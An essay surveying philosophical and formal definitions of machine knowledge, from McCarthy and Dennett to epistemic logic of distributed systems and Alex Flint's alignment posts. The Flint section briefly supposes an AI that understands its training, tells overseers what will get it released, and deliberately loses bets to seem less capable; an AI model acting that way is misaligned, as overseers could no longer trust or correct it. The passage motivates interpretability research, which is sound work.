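In drafts of a magazine article, *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, McCarthy (1983) takes up the charge of anthropomorphism and agrees that it has often led to intellectual disaster. People once explained lightning as the hammer of Thor or Zeus, so their technology for dealing with it was to placate the spirits. By his account, lightning rods took a century after Franklin invented them to fully replace prayer as a way of protecting churches.

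In a later draft, McCarthy says anthropomorphism is a good idea when it lets us say something we could not say as conveniently in another way. Someone who shouts "This terminal hates me!" and hits it is being silly. But McCarthy defends the instructions for an electric blanket, which warn that if the owner puts the control on a radiator, it will "think" the entire room is hot and make the bed too cold. He says the manufacturer could even have left off the quotation marks.

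McCarthy's best example is the sentence "The dog wants to go out." It is useful because it connects the dog's behavior, predictions about what the dog will do, and facts about its nervous system, and because we learn similar things from similar sentences about people. It isn't shorthand for any one of these, since a dog can show that it wants to go out in many ways, and most owners know nothing about its nervous system. An owner can say it without believing that the dog knows it is a dog.

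McCarthy also warns against ascribing qualities that a particular machine lacks, since people easily fool themselves when they want to believe something. The warning matters because convenience alone is a weak standard. Thor's anger was a false explanation of lightning, though presumably a convenient one.

### Newell's knowledge level

McCarthy's definitions are mostly about belief. Allen Newell, a computer scientist at Carnegie-Mellon University, proposed a definition of knowledge in August 1980, in the first presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. *The Knowledge Level* (Newell, 1980), published as a journal article in 1982, starts from the fact that engineers describe the same computer at several levels, such as circuits, logic and programs. Newell added one more level above programs. At this level a system is an *agent* with goals, possible actions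 and a body of knowledge, and its behavior follows the *principle of rationality*: if the agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. Knowledge is then whatever an observer can ascribe to the agent so that its behavior follows from this principle.

For example, an agent wants to reach Boston before noon and spend less than $50. It knows that the train and the plane arrive before noon and that the train and the bus cost less than $50.

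| Goal | Actions that the agent knows will achieve it |
|---|---|
| Arrive before noon | train, plane |
| Spend less than $50 | train, bus |
| Both | train |

Newell adds a rule that an agent prefers to satisfy two goals together if it can, so we predict that the agent will take the train. We can predict this without knowing whether the agent is a student or a travel program, or how it stores timetables.

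The method cannot always pick out a single action. Newell retells Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?*, in which a man must open one of two doors. A tiger waits behind one and a lady he will marry behind the other. The princess who loves him knows which is which and signals him to open one of them, but she would lose him either way. Even a complete list of what she knows and wants would not tell us which door she chose. Newell accepts that it may be impossible to describe whole ranges of behavior at the knowledge level.

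Newell also denies that knowledge is a structure one could find in the machine. A chess position is finite, but there is no obvious end to what a good player can work out about it, such as whether the queen can take the pawn, or whether she could if the bishop moved. An observer who ignores the details of the player's processing cannot say in advance where this list stops. McCarthy's table assigns beliefs to a machine's internal states, whereas Newell defines knowledge entirely by what it does. He still thinks the knowledge level really exists, and he treats its existence as a scientific hypothesis that could be wrong.

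Newell's definition doesn't exclude false information, as the ordinary word "knowledge" does. Suppose the railway has cancelled the train and the agent hasn't heard. It will still go to the station, and we predict this by ascribing to it the information that the train arrives before noon. That information is now false, so in the ordinary sense the agent cannot know it. Newell's definition as stated still allows it, because it requires only that the behavior follow from what we ascribe. Ascribing something closer to belief would predict the behavior equally well.

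### Searle's objection

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) rejects McCarthy's remark that "Machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs". He says openly that he is asserting his answer without argument. Humans have beliefs and thermostats don't, he says, and the study of the mind starts from such facts, so a theory that denies them is false. He asks readers to consider what it would take for a hunk of metal on the wall to have real beliefs, which have content, can be strong or weak, and may be anxious, dogmatic or superstitious. If thermostats had beliefs, he argues, the mind would be everywhere, and a science of the mind could not distinguish minds from livers and adding machines.

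According to Searle, we speak metaphorically when we say that a door "knows when to open because of its photoelectric cell", and we do so because tools extend our own purposes. He relies here on his paper's main argument, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese follows English rules for matching Chinese symbols by their shapes. The man's written answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding, and that any meaning a computer's symbols seem to have is in the minds of its programmers and users.

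McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, replies that he never claimed that telephones and light switches have beliefs. He thinks it is useful to ascribe beliefs to a system only when someone's knowledge about it is best expressed by ascribing beliefs that meet criteria like his. He had already written in 1979 that it is hard to ascribe beliefs to cars, though they are more complex than thermostats. A thermostat can qualify, he says, for instance when we explain to a child that the heat of a candle held beneath it tricks it into believing the room is too hot, so it shuts the furnace off. McCarthy also says that the man with the Chinese symbols does not understand Chinese, but that the process the man carries out may, if it meets certain other conditions.

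This is a good answer to the charge that the mind would be everywhere. Searle's demand that a belief be anxious or dogmatic is also weak, since it combines qualities that McCarthy deliberately separated. And asserting that thermostats have no beliefs won't persuade anyone who is prepared to say they do. But Searle also wants the line between the mental and the non-mental to be intrinsic to the systems, not in the eye of the beholder, because otherwise a beholder could treat hurricanes as mental and people as non-mental. McCarthy's reply makes this problem worse, because the "someone" in its phrase "someone's knowledge" is a beholder.

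### Dennett on why the thermostat is a thin case

The philosopher Daniel Dennett accepts that a thermostat can have beliefs, but he tries to show that whether something has beliefs does not depend on the observer. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways to predict what something will do. From the *physical stance*, we use its composition and the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, we assume that it will work as designed, so we can predict that an alarm clock will ring even if we don't know what is inside it. From the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett claims that a believer is simply any system whose behavior we can predict reliably and in abundance from the intentional stance.

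Dennett's test case is a lectern. We could say that it believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. The lectern does stay put, but we already knew it would and chose the belief and desire to fit, so the intentional stance gives us no new predictive power.

A better physicist might not need the intentional stance for people either. Dennett imagines Martians who can calculate the movements of every particle on Wall Street, and argues that they would still miss something real. A broker could order 500 shares of General Motors with countless different movements of his fingers and vocal cords, and the market would respond in the same way. Someone who calculates only the movements does not see what these orders have in common. So Dennett says that we are free to adopt the stance or not, but whether it would succeed is an objective fact.

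A related example from McCarthy makes the need for mental words look less like a human weakness. He imagines robots built inside the Game of Life, a grid whose cells follow a few simple rules. The robots know all the rules and the exact starting position, but their simulations always run slower than their world. No general shortcut is possible either, because a robot with one could predict its own action and then do something else. McCarthy claims, without proof, that a successful robot would therefore have to ascribe beliefs and goals to other robots.

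Dennett calls the thermostat about as degenerate a case of belief as could hold our attention. The same control mechanism could regulate the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. Its state means "too cold" only because of what somebody has connected it to, and it could be interpreted differently, just as a short cryptogram can have more than one solution. Now suppose the device can also see when people are shivering, hear their complaints, infer from geography that Winnipeg is cold in December, buy its own fuel and check the weather stripping. Each addition makes it harder to find anything else the machine could control, and eventually it is reasonable to say that it has beliefs about heat and about this particular room.

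This also helps with Searle's challenge about content. As he said, the simple thermostat's states get nearly all their meaning from us. But Dennett treats this as a matter of degree, and the richer a machine's connections to the world, the less freely we can reinterpret it. Searle would deny that any amount of connection is enough. He argues that a man inside a robot with cameras and limbs, shuffling symbols by the rules, would still understand nothing.

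Someone who accepts the stance can still ascribe too much to a machine. McCarthy complained that Dennett had done so with the chess programs of the 1970s. McCarthy thought these programs had beliefs about particular positions but almost none about chess in general, and that this accounted for many of their weaknesses. An opponent who assumed that such a program understood why a backward pawn is bad would have predicted the wrong moves.

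### Whether usefulness can settle the question

Suppose a child and an engineer look at the same thermostat. The child predicts it better by attributing beliefs to it, while the engineer understands the mechanism and doesn't need to. If usefulness to the observer made the ascription true, the thermostat would have beliefs for the child and none for the engineer. Dennett rightly finds this intolerable. The essay *Grokking the Intentional Stance* draws a more modest lesson from him, that people should stop debating whether an AI system will "be" an agent and ask how much sense it makes to consider it one, given the information available to them. This is good advice for predicting a system, but the answer may change as we learn more, even if the system stays the same.

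An ascription can also be useful when it is hard to believe. An electrician told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking second-best paths. The electrician's advice, to protect a water pump by giving the lightning a better path, was sound. Worshippers of Thor also had a theory about what was behind lightning, but their advice was bad. Usefulness is a reason to prefer the electrician's sentence to theirs, but it is little reason to think that lightning wants anything.

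Jonathan Bennett, another philosopher, sets a stricter condition in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. Explaining behavior by beliefs is justified only if it unites facts that a mechanistic explanation would treat separately. An animal, for example, seeks food in many ways and in response to many sensory inputs. No single chemical explanation covers just these behaviors, but in all of them the animal wants food and does what it thinks will get it. An ordinary thermostat seems to fail this condition, because one mechanism explains every occasion on which it closes the switch. McCarthy could answer that different thermostats use different mechanisms, but "a device that switches on the heat below a set temperature" covers them all without mentioning belief. This condition is an improvement, since whether a single mechanism explains the behavior doesn't depend on whether the observer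 knows about it.

Even if we grant that the thermostat has beliefs, *knowing* requires something more. Suppose the child holds her candle under the thermostat on a day when sunlight has already made the room too hot. The thermostat believes that the room is too hot, but it is right only by luck, like Smith with his ten coins. Its belief and behavior are the same as they would be without the candle, so saying "it knows" doesn't make an observer's predictions about the furnace any worse.

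McCarthy's method for handling "what if" questions shows what is wrong. A simple theory of the situation treats the room's temperature and the candle's heat as separate quantities. If we lower the room's temperature to 60 degrees and leave the candle's heat unchanged, the thermostat still believes the room is too hot. Without the candle, it would have believed the room was too cold. Saying that the thermostat knows is therefore a claim about how its state depends on the room, and that claim can be false even when every prediction about the furnace comes true.

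## A networked processor that knows its message arrived

In the 1980s, computer scientists defined knowledge exactly, in terms of how a machine's state depends on its surroundings. Engineers who design networks often explain that once the sender receives an acknowledgement, it knows that its packet of data has arrived, so it can discard its copy. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, complained that formal proofs about such designs avoided the word "know" and were hard to follow. Their paper, first presented in 1984, defines the word so that proofs can use it.

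Halpern and Moses accept more than one definition of knowledge. For some purposes, they say, we might say that a processor knows a fact only if a particular part of its memory explicitly contains it. But their main definition doesn't require the processor to store any sentences.

### Runs, points and local states

*Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995) gives what became the textbook version. It describes a group of processes, which we can think of as programs running on connected machines. A *run* is one possible complete history of the group and its surroundings, and a *point* is a particular time in a particular run. At each point, every process has a *local state*, which contains all the information it has access to. The *system* is the set of all possible runs.

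A process knows a statement at a point if the statement is true at every point in the system where the process has the same local state. If we write sᵢ(r, t) for the local state of process i at time t in run r, and Kᵢφ for "process i knows φ", the definition is:

Kᵢφ is true at (r, t) if and only if φ is true at every point (r′, t′) in the system for which sᵢ(r′, t′) = sᵢ(r, t)

Suppose the thermostat's state is "too hot". If in some possible run a child holds a candle near it in a cold room, the thermostat is in the same state at a point where the room is cold, so it never knows that the room is too hot. It does know if no possible run contains a candle or anything else that could cause a false reading.

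Several properties of knowledge follow almost immediately:

- Knowledge is factive. Every point has the same local state as itself, so the present point is always one of those at which φ has to be true.
- Knowledge is closed under implication. If "the bit is 1" and "if the bit is 1, the alarm is on" are true at all the relevant points, then so is "the alarm is on".
- A process that knows something also knows that it knows it. Points that share a local state have the same set of alternatives, so if φ is true throughout the set, the process knows φ at every point in it.
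- A process that doesn't know something knows that it doesn't. If φ is false at one point in the set, the process fails to know φ at every point in it.

Logicians call the logic with these properties S5. According to Fagin and colleagues, philosophers have argued vociferously against the last property in particular. The definition fits people badly in at least this respect. Gettier's Smith, for example, does not know that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket, and he does not know that he doesn't know it.

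### Two machines and an unreliable line

In one of Fagin and colleagues' examples, a sender S has one bit, 0 or 1, to send to a receiver R. The line between them may lose messages in either direction but never alters them. S keeps sending the bit until it receives an acknowledgement from R. Suppose the bit is 1 and S then acknowledges R's acknowledgement.

| What has just arrived | What the recipient now knows | What the other machine still doesn't know |
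|---|---|---|
| The bit, at R | The bit is 1 | S doesn't know that R knows the bit |
| R's acknowledgement, at S | R knows the bit | R doesn't know that S knows this |
| S's acknowledgement, at R | S knows that R knows the bit | S doesn't know that R knows this |

After the first message, R knows the bit because R can only be in its present state if S's bit is 1. S doesn't yet know that R knows, because S would be in the same state if the line had lost the message. Every entry in the last column has the same explanation, which is that whoever sent the latest message would be in the same state if it had never arrived.

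In the original version of the example, there is no second acknowledgement, and S stops sending the bit once R's acknowledgement arrives. R never knows that its acknowledgement got through, however long the silence lasts, because the line might have lost everything S sent in the meantime. It may be overwhelmingly probable that S has stopped, but the definition requires the statement to be true at *every* point where R has the same local state.

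Engineers can use this analysis to decide when a machine should act. If S stops sending before it knows that R knows the bit, R may never receive it. Engineers can therefore start from the rule that S must keep sending until it knows that R knows the bit, then work out which event gives S that knowledge.

### Common knowledge and the coordinated attack

Each message in the example adds one more level of knowing that someone else knows. A group has *common knowledge* of a fact if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

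Even the second level of such a chain can affect what people are able to work out. Suppose Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both can already see. He then asks repeatedly whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy, and they answer at the same time. The first time, both say no. Alice now reasons that if her forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and would have said yes, so she must be muddy. Bob reasons in the same way, and the second time both say yes. Without the announcement, they would have kept answering no. Alice would have known that there was mud, but not that Bob knew it, because her own forehead might have been clean. Telling each child secretly would not have worked either, because neither would have known what the other had heard.

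Alice and Bob need only two levels, but no finite number is enough in the coordinated attack problem. Two generals are camped on opposite hills and will win only if they attack at the same time. They have no plan yet, and they can communicate only by messenger, whom the enemy may capture. Halpern and Moses ask how long the generals will take to coordinate an attack on a night when every messenger happens to get through.

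The generals can't coordinate an attack if each insists on a guarantee that the other will attack too. Suppose some procedure provided that guarantee and led to an attack after ten messages had arrived. The general who sent the tenth message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so he would also have attacked if it hadn't. Since the procedure guarantees that they attack together, the other general would have attacked without it as well, so nine messages are enough. Repeating the argument removes the remaining messages one by one, until the generals attack without any having arrived. This contradicts the assumption that they start with no plan.

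Halpern and Moses explain this result in terms of knowledge. They prove that whenever generals who follow a correct procedure attack, it is common knowledge that they are attacking. They also prove that when communication is unreliable, delivered messages cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have been common knowledge without them. Generals who share a clock can still have common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock. Generals who follow a correct procedure therefore never attack.

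The second of these proofs applies to any way of ascribing knowledge on which processors know only true things and what a processor knows depends only on its own history. Someone who rejects the definition of knowledge by possible states would therefore also have to reject one of these two modest conditions to avoid the result.

The generals can still win despite this result. If messengers get through often enough, a procedure can make it highly probable, though never certain, that if one general attacks, the other does too.

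Even when delivery is guaranteed, uncertainty about the delay can prevent common knowledge. Suppose every message arrives either at once or after exactly one second, and R2 sends D2 a message with no time written on it. R2 has to wait one second before it knows that D2 has the message. D2 can't rule out that the message arrived instantly, so it must wait a second after receiving it before it knows that R2 knows this. Each further round of "R2 knows that D2 knows" takes another second, so common knowledge would take infinitely many seconds. If every message took exactly one second, they would have common knowledge after one second.

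Halpern and Moses point out that, strictly, people are no better off. It is always somewhat uncertain exactly when each child took in the father's announcement, so it never becomes common knowledge that someone is muddy. This seems absurd, since people and computers coordinate all the time. They answer that only perfectly simultaneous action requires full common knowledge, and most tasks require less. For example, it is often enough that everyone comes to know a fact within a short interval, that everyone knows this will happen within a short interval, and so on. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) proposed a revised notion of common knowledge for situations where the traditional kind never arises. The exact definition let people see which requirement they had to relax.

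### Robots, wires and likeness to people

Others applied the same idea to a machine and its physical surroundings. Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, criticized the prevailing view that a machine knows a fact only if it stores a sentence expressing it or can derive one from other stored sentences. On his *situated-automata* approach, what a machine knows depends on how its state relates to the state of its environment over time.

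A robot might have a switch that closes exactly when there is an obstacle in front of it. When the switch is closed, the robot knows that there is an obstacle, although it contains no word for "obstacle". A second robot that permanently stores the sentence "there is an obstacle ahead" never knows that there is an obstacle, even when there is one, because it would store the same sentence if the path were clear. So unlike McDermott's entry about happiness, the first robot's knowledge doesn't depend on English labels.

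Engineers could build machines on this basis. In *The Synthesis of Digital Machines with Provable Epistemic Properties*, Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986) argued that a machine's knowledge can obey the laws of S5 without the machine storing any formulas. According to an overview of agent designs, on a page titled *Rosenschein and Kaelbling*, the designer specifies the agent in a logic of knowledge and then compiles the specification into a digital machine that manipulates no symbols and provably responds within a fixed time.

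None of this depends on likeness to humans. The definition does not mention consciousness, language or belief, and unlike Newell's, it does not mention behavior either. Fagin and colleagues admit that it may seem strange to think of wires as knowing facts, but they find it useful to ascribe knowledge "even to wires". If we replaced "knows" with "G0034" throughout the proof about the generals, the proof would still work, because it depends only on which points share a local state. Yemini and Cohen had already proved the result without using the word, by comparing many scenarios. Halpern and Moses think talking about knowledge captures the same argument more intuitively.

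Searle would presumably reply that a theory on which wires know things is not a theory of knowledge, and it certainly can't tell us which things have minds. But Fagin and colleagues never offered it for that purpose. They say only that their use of "knowledge" matches at least one way people already use the word, as when an engineer says that one process doesn't know that another is faulty. This seems right for a conversation between engineers, but it would be a poor defense of a newspaper headline about machines that know things, because most readers would expect a machine that knows something to be able to do something with that knowledge.

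### Knowing too much

Closure under implication means that a processor knows everything that follows from what it knows, even when the consequence takes many steps to derive. Suppose a processor's memory contains a 600-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The number has the same two prime factors at every point where the processor has that memory, so the processor knows what they are, even if no computer on Earth could find them. Mathematical truths hold at every point, whatever is in memory, so every process and every wire knows all of them.

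In *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, Halpern and Pucella discuss several ways to deal with this problem. One is to require *awareness*, so that a processor knows a statement only if the statement is true at all the points the processor considers possible and the processor is aware of it. This blocks the unwanted conclusions, but someone still has to specify which statements a processor is aware of and what that awareness consists of.

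*Algorithmic knowledge* gives a more concrete answer. A process knows a statement if its procedure for answering questions says "Yes" when asked about that statement. The processor in the example no longer knows the factors of its number unless its procedure can find them. *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* points out that we can treat this as a kind of awareness if the procedure's definite answers are always correct. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) suggests that when we ask whether a person knows the rules of bridge, we may similarly be asking whether they have a way to answer a large range of questions in a reasonable time.

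This improvement has a drawback. *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge* notes that algorithmic knowledge in general has no interesting logical properties, because the procedure can be anything. A procedure might return "Yes" for "the line is up" and for "the bit is 1", but not for "the line is up and the bit is 1". To prove anything useful, we have to say more about which procedures we mean.

A similar difficulty arises when a machine's state contains information that the machine can't use. Suppose a spy intercepts an encrypted message but doesn't have the key. If only one original message could have produced the encrypted text, the spy's state determines what the message says, so by the simple definition she knows what it says, which would make encryption pointless. *Modeling Adversaries in a Logic for Security Protocol Analysis* describes one repair that treats messages encrypted with unknown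 keys as indistinguishable to her. But this does not directly represent how much computing she can do. With algorithmic knowledge, we can specify what she can compute, including that she may be able to compare two encrypted messages without reading either.

The simple definition is useful for proving that something is impossible, because under it a machine knows every consequence of its information. If the generals can't coordinate even with all that knowledge, being cleverer wouldn't help them. The definition is much less suitable for showing that a machine *can* do something.

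### Who chooses the possible runs

The definition also depends on which runs count as possible, and Fagin and colleagues acknowledge that the designer or analyst chooses these. In their example, R knows the bit only because they assume the line never alters a message. If we add one run in which the line turns a 0 into a 1, R no longer knows that the bit is 1, although nothing about R has changed.

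The choice can have subtle effects. Suppose the people who enter facts into a database always enter a certain statement first if it is true. If the first entry is something else, the database knows that the statement is false, even though nobody entered that.

*What Can Machines Know?* (Fagin, Halpern and Vardi, 1986) gives a stranger example with two robots, Alice and Bob. Alice doesn't know whether some statement is true, but she knows that either it is true and Bob knows it, or it is false and Bob doesn't know that it is false. If the statement is about the weather, this state is impossible under some natural assumptions, including that neither robot forgets anything and that Bob can always send Alice a message. If the statement were false, Bob could tell Alice that he doesn't know it to be true, and she could infer that it is false. The robots would then have discovered a fact about the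 weather just by talking, when neither had any information about it. But the state is possible if the statement is that the line between them is working. Suppose Alice sends "Hello" and Bob receives it. Bob now knows that the line works. Alice doesn't, but she knows that if it were broken, Bob wouldn't know that it was.

The definition might also seem circular. *A Theory of Machine Learning* (2024) argues that we can't fully explain knowledge as truth in all epistemically possible worlds, because these are just the worlds that are possible as far as someone knows. Using local states avoids the most obvious version of this circle, since we can compare two memory states without first asking what anyone knows. Sergot's lecture notes, *‘Interpreted Systems’ and Epistemic Logic* (2008), present this approach as an example of "computationally grounded" semantics, as opposed to models whose worlds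 have no clear connection to a computer's states. But the definition is still circular if an analyst decides which runs are possible by asking what the process knows.

This dependence is tolerable for a network because engineers can write down how the machines and the line behave. Two people who disagree about whether R knows the bit can check the analyst's chosen assumption against the specification, and perhaps test the line.

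### Applying the definition to a trained network

A language model has no comparable specification. Suppose we ask whether a model knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany. If the possible runs differ only in what users type, Berlin is the capital at every point. The model therefore knows it, but so does an untrained model with random weights. Halpern and Moses note that even a processor whose state never changes knows every fact that is true throughout the system.

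We therefore need runs in which Germany has a different capital, say Bonn, and the training text differs accordingly. The local state should then include the weights. But if we allow a run in which Bonn is the capital and everyone who wrote about Germany was mistaken or lying, training could produce exactly the same weights. The model then doesn't know that Berlin is the capital, and for the same reason it knows hardly anything else about the world. If we exclude such runs, it probably does know that Berlin is the capital, but it may also know too much. Changing one comma in the training text would probably change some of the billions of weights very slightly, so the exact weights might determine almost everything about the text. The model would then know how many commas the text contained.

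The Othello network seems to be an easier case, because the possible runs are the legal games. The local state is the network's activations after a series of moves, and the statement is that a particular square is black. The activations consist of many precise numbers, so two games with different boards will probably never produce the same ones. If so, the network knows the board, but an untrained network with random weights probably does too.

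A more basic problem is that, by this definition, a notebook containing the moves knows at least as much about the board as the network does, however much the network computes. The weights are now fixed, so the same moves always produce the same activations, and the list of moves already determines anything the activations determine. This is the spy's problem again, but it matters more here because researchers are usually interested in how training makes information usable.

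We could treat two sets of activations as the same local state if some chosen measurement gives the same result for both. Halpern and Moses allow this by letting the analyst choose how finely to distinguish a processor's possible histories, but the choice needs a justification. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025) makes its definitions depend on similar choices, so that a network is a model of a set of logical statements only under a stated interpretation of its states and a stated way of combining them. Knowledge would also require the measurement to be perfectly accurate, which is demanding. If it gives "black" in a million games and the square is white in one of them, the network never knows that the square is black. We could require only a strong statistical connection, as definitions based on mutual information do, but then the network could count as knowing something false.

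Algorithmic knowledge looks more promising for language models, because a model is already a procedure for answering questions. We can ask it whether Berlin is the capital of Germany and check that it says yes. But a model that says yes to everything would pass this test, so it must also answer other questions correctly. No current model is right about everything, so somebody has to decide which other questions count and how many errors are acceptable. This is the generality problem that process reliabilists face with people, and the exact definition of a local state does not solve it.

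## Flint's search for a physical definition of knowledge

Alex Flint, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend), wanted a definition of knowledge that would work for machines without a specification. *The accumulation of knowledge* (Flint, 2021) is a series of online posts about what it means, in terms of physics, for knowledge to build up in one part of a closed system. In the opening post, *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, Flint imagines a closed shipping container with animals, plants and computers inside, and asks what would make it true to say that knowledge is accumulating in a particular region of it.

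Flint required his definition to give necessary and sufficient conditions for knowledge without taking "agent" or "computer" as basic terms. It also had to work in the Game of Life, where nobody has marked which cells belong to a robot and which to its surroundings. He wanted only an account of what a knowledge detector would have to detect, not a practical way to detect it.

### Building a machine and interpreting one

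Flint's reasons were practical. Developers who train a network do not write its contents, so they may release one that knows more than they expect. His mild example is a robot vacuum cleaner that learns about the behavior of the people in the house. A more worrying system would come to understand its own training and give whatever answers would persuade its overseers to release it. The overseers could not rely on questioning such a system. When a reader suggested measuring knowledge by the bets a system will accept, Flint replied that a deceptive system might deliberately lose money to look less capable. He therefore wanted to examine the inside of the machine, which meant he needed to know what knowledge would look like there.

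Probability theory offers a definition of knowledge, but it is mostly useful for building machines. On this definition, a machine's knowledge is a set of claims, each with a probability that the machine updates as evidence comes in. An engineer who builds a machine this way can point to the place in memory that holds 0.7 for "it will rain tomorrow". Nobody can do that for a trained network without first working out how the network represents rain, if it does. Flint thinks researchers might be able to show that a particular network approximates probabilistic reasoning, but they would have to do a lot of work for each network. He compares probability theory to the assembly manual for a particular desktop computer, which helps people build that computer but would be a poor definition of computation. Rohin Shah points out in his summary of the series for the Alignment Newsletter that people also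 know things without being ideal probabilistic reasoners.

Flint therefore starts with a machine and looks for a statement of what it knows. Rosenschein and Kaelbling worked in the opposite direction, deriving a machine from a statement of what it should know.

### Resemblance

Under the first candidate definition, knowledge accumulates in a region (the "map") as that region comes to look more like the whole system (the "territory"). This works for a paper street map, because the shade of each spot helps us predict how much light the matching part of the city reflects, and vice versa.

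Flint's counterexample is the same map stored as a computer file. The file may describe every street, but the charges in the memory cells do not look like a city. The counterexample holds, since nobody would say that a navigator loses knowledge by scanning a chart. If we may choose any decoding, we can make almost any large collection of objects resemble almost anything. So a defender who replied that the file resembles the city once decoded would be relying on a resemblance that comes from our choice of decoding.

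### Mutual information

The next candidate avoids this problem, because it does not depend on how a region represents anything. Mutual information measures how much we learn about one thing by examining another. It uses the concept of entropy, written H, which in simple cases is the number of yes-or-no questions we need in order to identify something's state. If M is a computer's memory and E is its environment, then:

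I(M; E) = H(M) + H(E) − H(M, E)

H(M, E) is the number of questions we need to identify both states together. If we can learn something about the environment from the memory, we need fewer questions to identify the two states together than separately, and the mutual information is the difference.

Suppose a computer scans the container for a box that is equally likely to be in any of the four corners. We need two yes-or-no questions to find it ("Is it at the front?" and "Is it on the left?"), so H(E) is 2 bits. We run the experiment many times with the box in different corners, because a single snapshot has no mutual information.

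| State of the memory | H(M) | H(E) | H(M, E) | I(M; E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank, before the scan | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Records only "left" or "right" | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Records the exact corner | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

On this definition, the computer gains two bits of knowledge, and we could in principle measure the gain without knowing that the object is a computer.

Light that bounces off the box reaches the camera, but it also reaches the computer's casing, where each photon may disturb an electron or break a chemical bond. The casing therefore accumulates information about the box too. Flint's counterexample is a rock orbiting the Earth, which accumulates an enormous amount of information about human affairs in the same way. Flint denies that this information is knowledge.

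One reader objected that other disturbances might obscure the traces in the rock. Suppose an electron ends up in one state if a lamp and some random disturbance are both on or both off, and in the other state if they differ. If the disturbance is as likely to be on as off, we can learn nothing about the lamp from the electron alone. It takes one question to find the state of the lamp, one to find the state of the electron and two to find both, so the mutual information is zero. This is a good reason to doubt that a real rock has as much information as Flint supposes, but the definition still has a problem because some inert objects clearly do keep such traces. A curtain that has faded except behind a bookcase has information about where the bookcase stood, yet few people would say that the curtain knows where it stood.

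Another reader, duck_master, accepted that the rock does know about human affairs, at least if we consider it in all its quantum detail. This is consistent, and no stranger than saying that wires know things. But Flint wanted a definition he could use to decide when to switch off a vacuum cleaner, which he would do if it had acquired a sophisticated understanding of psychology. A definition doesn't help with that if it implies that the dustbin has the same understanding.

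Flint concluded that information is necessary for knowledge but not sufficient. Even the claim that it is necessary needs a qualification, because mutual information with something that never varies is always zero. A computer that finds the prime factors of a known number therefore gains none. If Berlin is the capital of Germany in every run we consider, no language model has any information about Germany's capital, yet every model knows it under the possible-states definition. Mutual information also doesn't depend on whether a record is true. A computer that always records the corner diagonally opposite the box has the full two bits of information about the box's location, because anyone who knows about the error can correct for it.

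### The data recorder and the robot vacuum

In *Knowledge is not just digital abstraction layers*, Flint tries to exclude the rock by ignoring microscopic detail. A digital abstraction layer groups a system's detailed physical states so that the current group is enough to predict the next one. In a computer, many arrangements of electrons in a memory cell count as "high" and many others as "low". If we know which cells are high and which are low, we can predict the computer's next step without knowing where any electron is. Most groupings do not allow this. For example, if we knew only whether each row in the Game of Life had an odd or even number of live cells, we could not predict whether each row's number would be odd or even at the next step.

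The third candidate definition is mutual information between the high-level states of such a layer and the detailed state of the whole system. A computer's memory is such a layer, and so are genes, with their four chemical letters, but the disturbed electrons in a rock are not.

Flint had also hoped that mutual information would explain self-knowledge. Every object has complete mutual information with itself, so a rock is "a perfect map of itself", but a computer that examines its own processor with an electron microscope learns something. Flint proposed measuring self-knowledge as the mutual information between the computer's high-level and detailed states. A reader pointed out that the detailed state already fixes the high-level one, so this quantity is just the entropy of the high-level state. A computer could therefore score higher on this measure by filling its memory with random digits.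 Flint agreed that he had overlooked this.

His main counterexample is a computer that stores every image from its camera and does nothing else with them. It has at least as much information about its surroundings as a computer that uses the images to build a model of them. Flint says he would be mildly concerned if he discovered that his vacuum was recording its sensor data, but much more concerned if it was using the data to build sophisticated models of human psychology.

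An example shows why no version of mutual information can capture the difference. Suppose the vacuum has recorded, hour by hour for a month, whether its owner was at home. It then works out that she is away on weekdays from nine to five, stores this rule and deletes the records. The rule came entirely from the records, so it cannot contain more information about her than they did, and it probably contains much less. By the third definition, the vacuum now knows less, even though it is much better prepared to plan around her absence.

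This counterexample is a strong objection to using mutual information to measure *how much* a machine knows, but a weaker objection to using it to decide *whether* a machine knows anything, since Flint grants that the recorder has some knowledge. The amount matters for his purposes, though, because almost every device with a sensor knows something. Other researchers have proposed measures of information for an observer with limited background knowledge. Processing can add information on those measures, but someone has to specify the observer.

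### Knowledge as what precipitates action

The vacuum's rule is valuable because the vacuum can act on it, so Flint next tried to define knowledge by its effect on action. *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* describes a computer that has to send a message to a satellite with only enough power to transmit once. At first it would do about equally well wherever the satellite was. As it collects signals and settles on a position, it becomes better prepared for a satellite there and worse prepared for one anywhere else. On this account, knowledge commits a machine to the world being a particular way.

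Flint turns this into a test by proposing to "kidnap" an agent from its environment, put it into many similar ones, and compare its performance there with how it would have performed if it had been there from the start. The more the move hurts its performance, the more knowledge it had accumulated. For example, suppose a go-kart uses a camera to estimate the shape of the next turn and plans accordingly. Just as it enters a right turn, we freeze the world and replace the right turn with a left one. The kart has already begun to steer right, so it handles the left turn worse than if it had approached a left turn normally. A second kart drives straight until it hits a wall, corrects a little and continues, so it handles the left turn equally badly either way.

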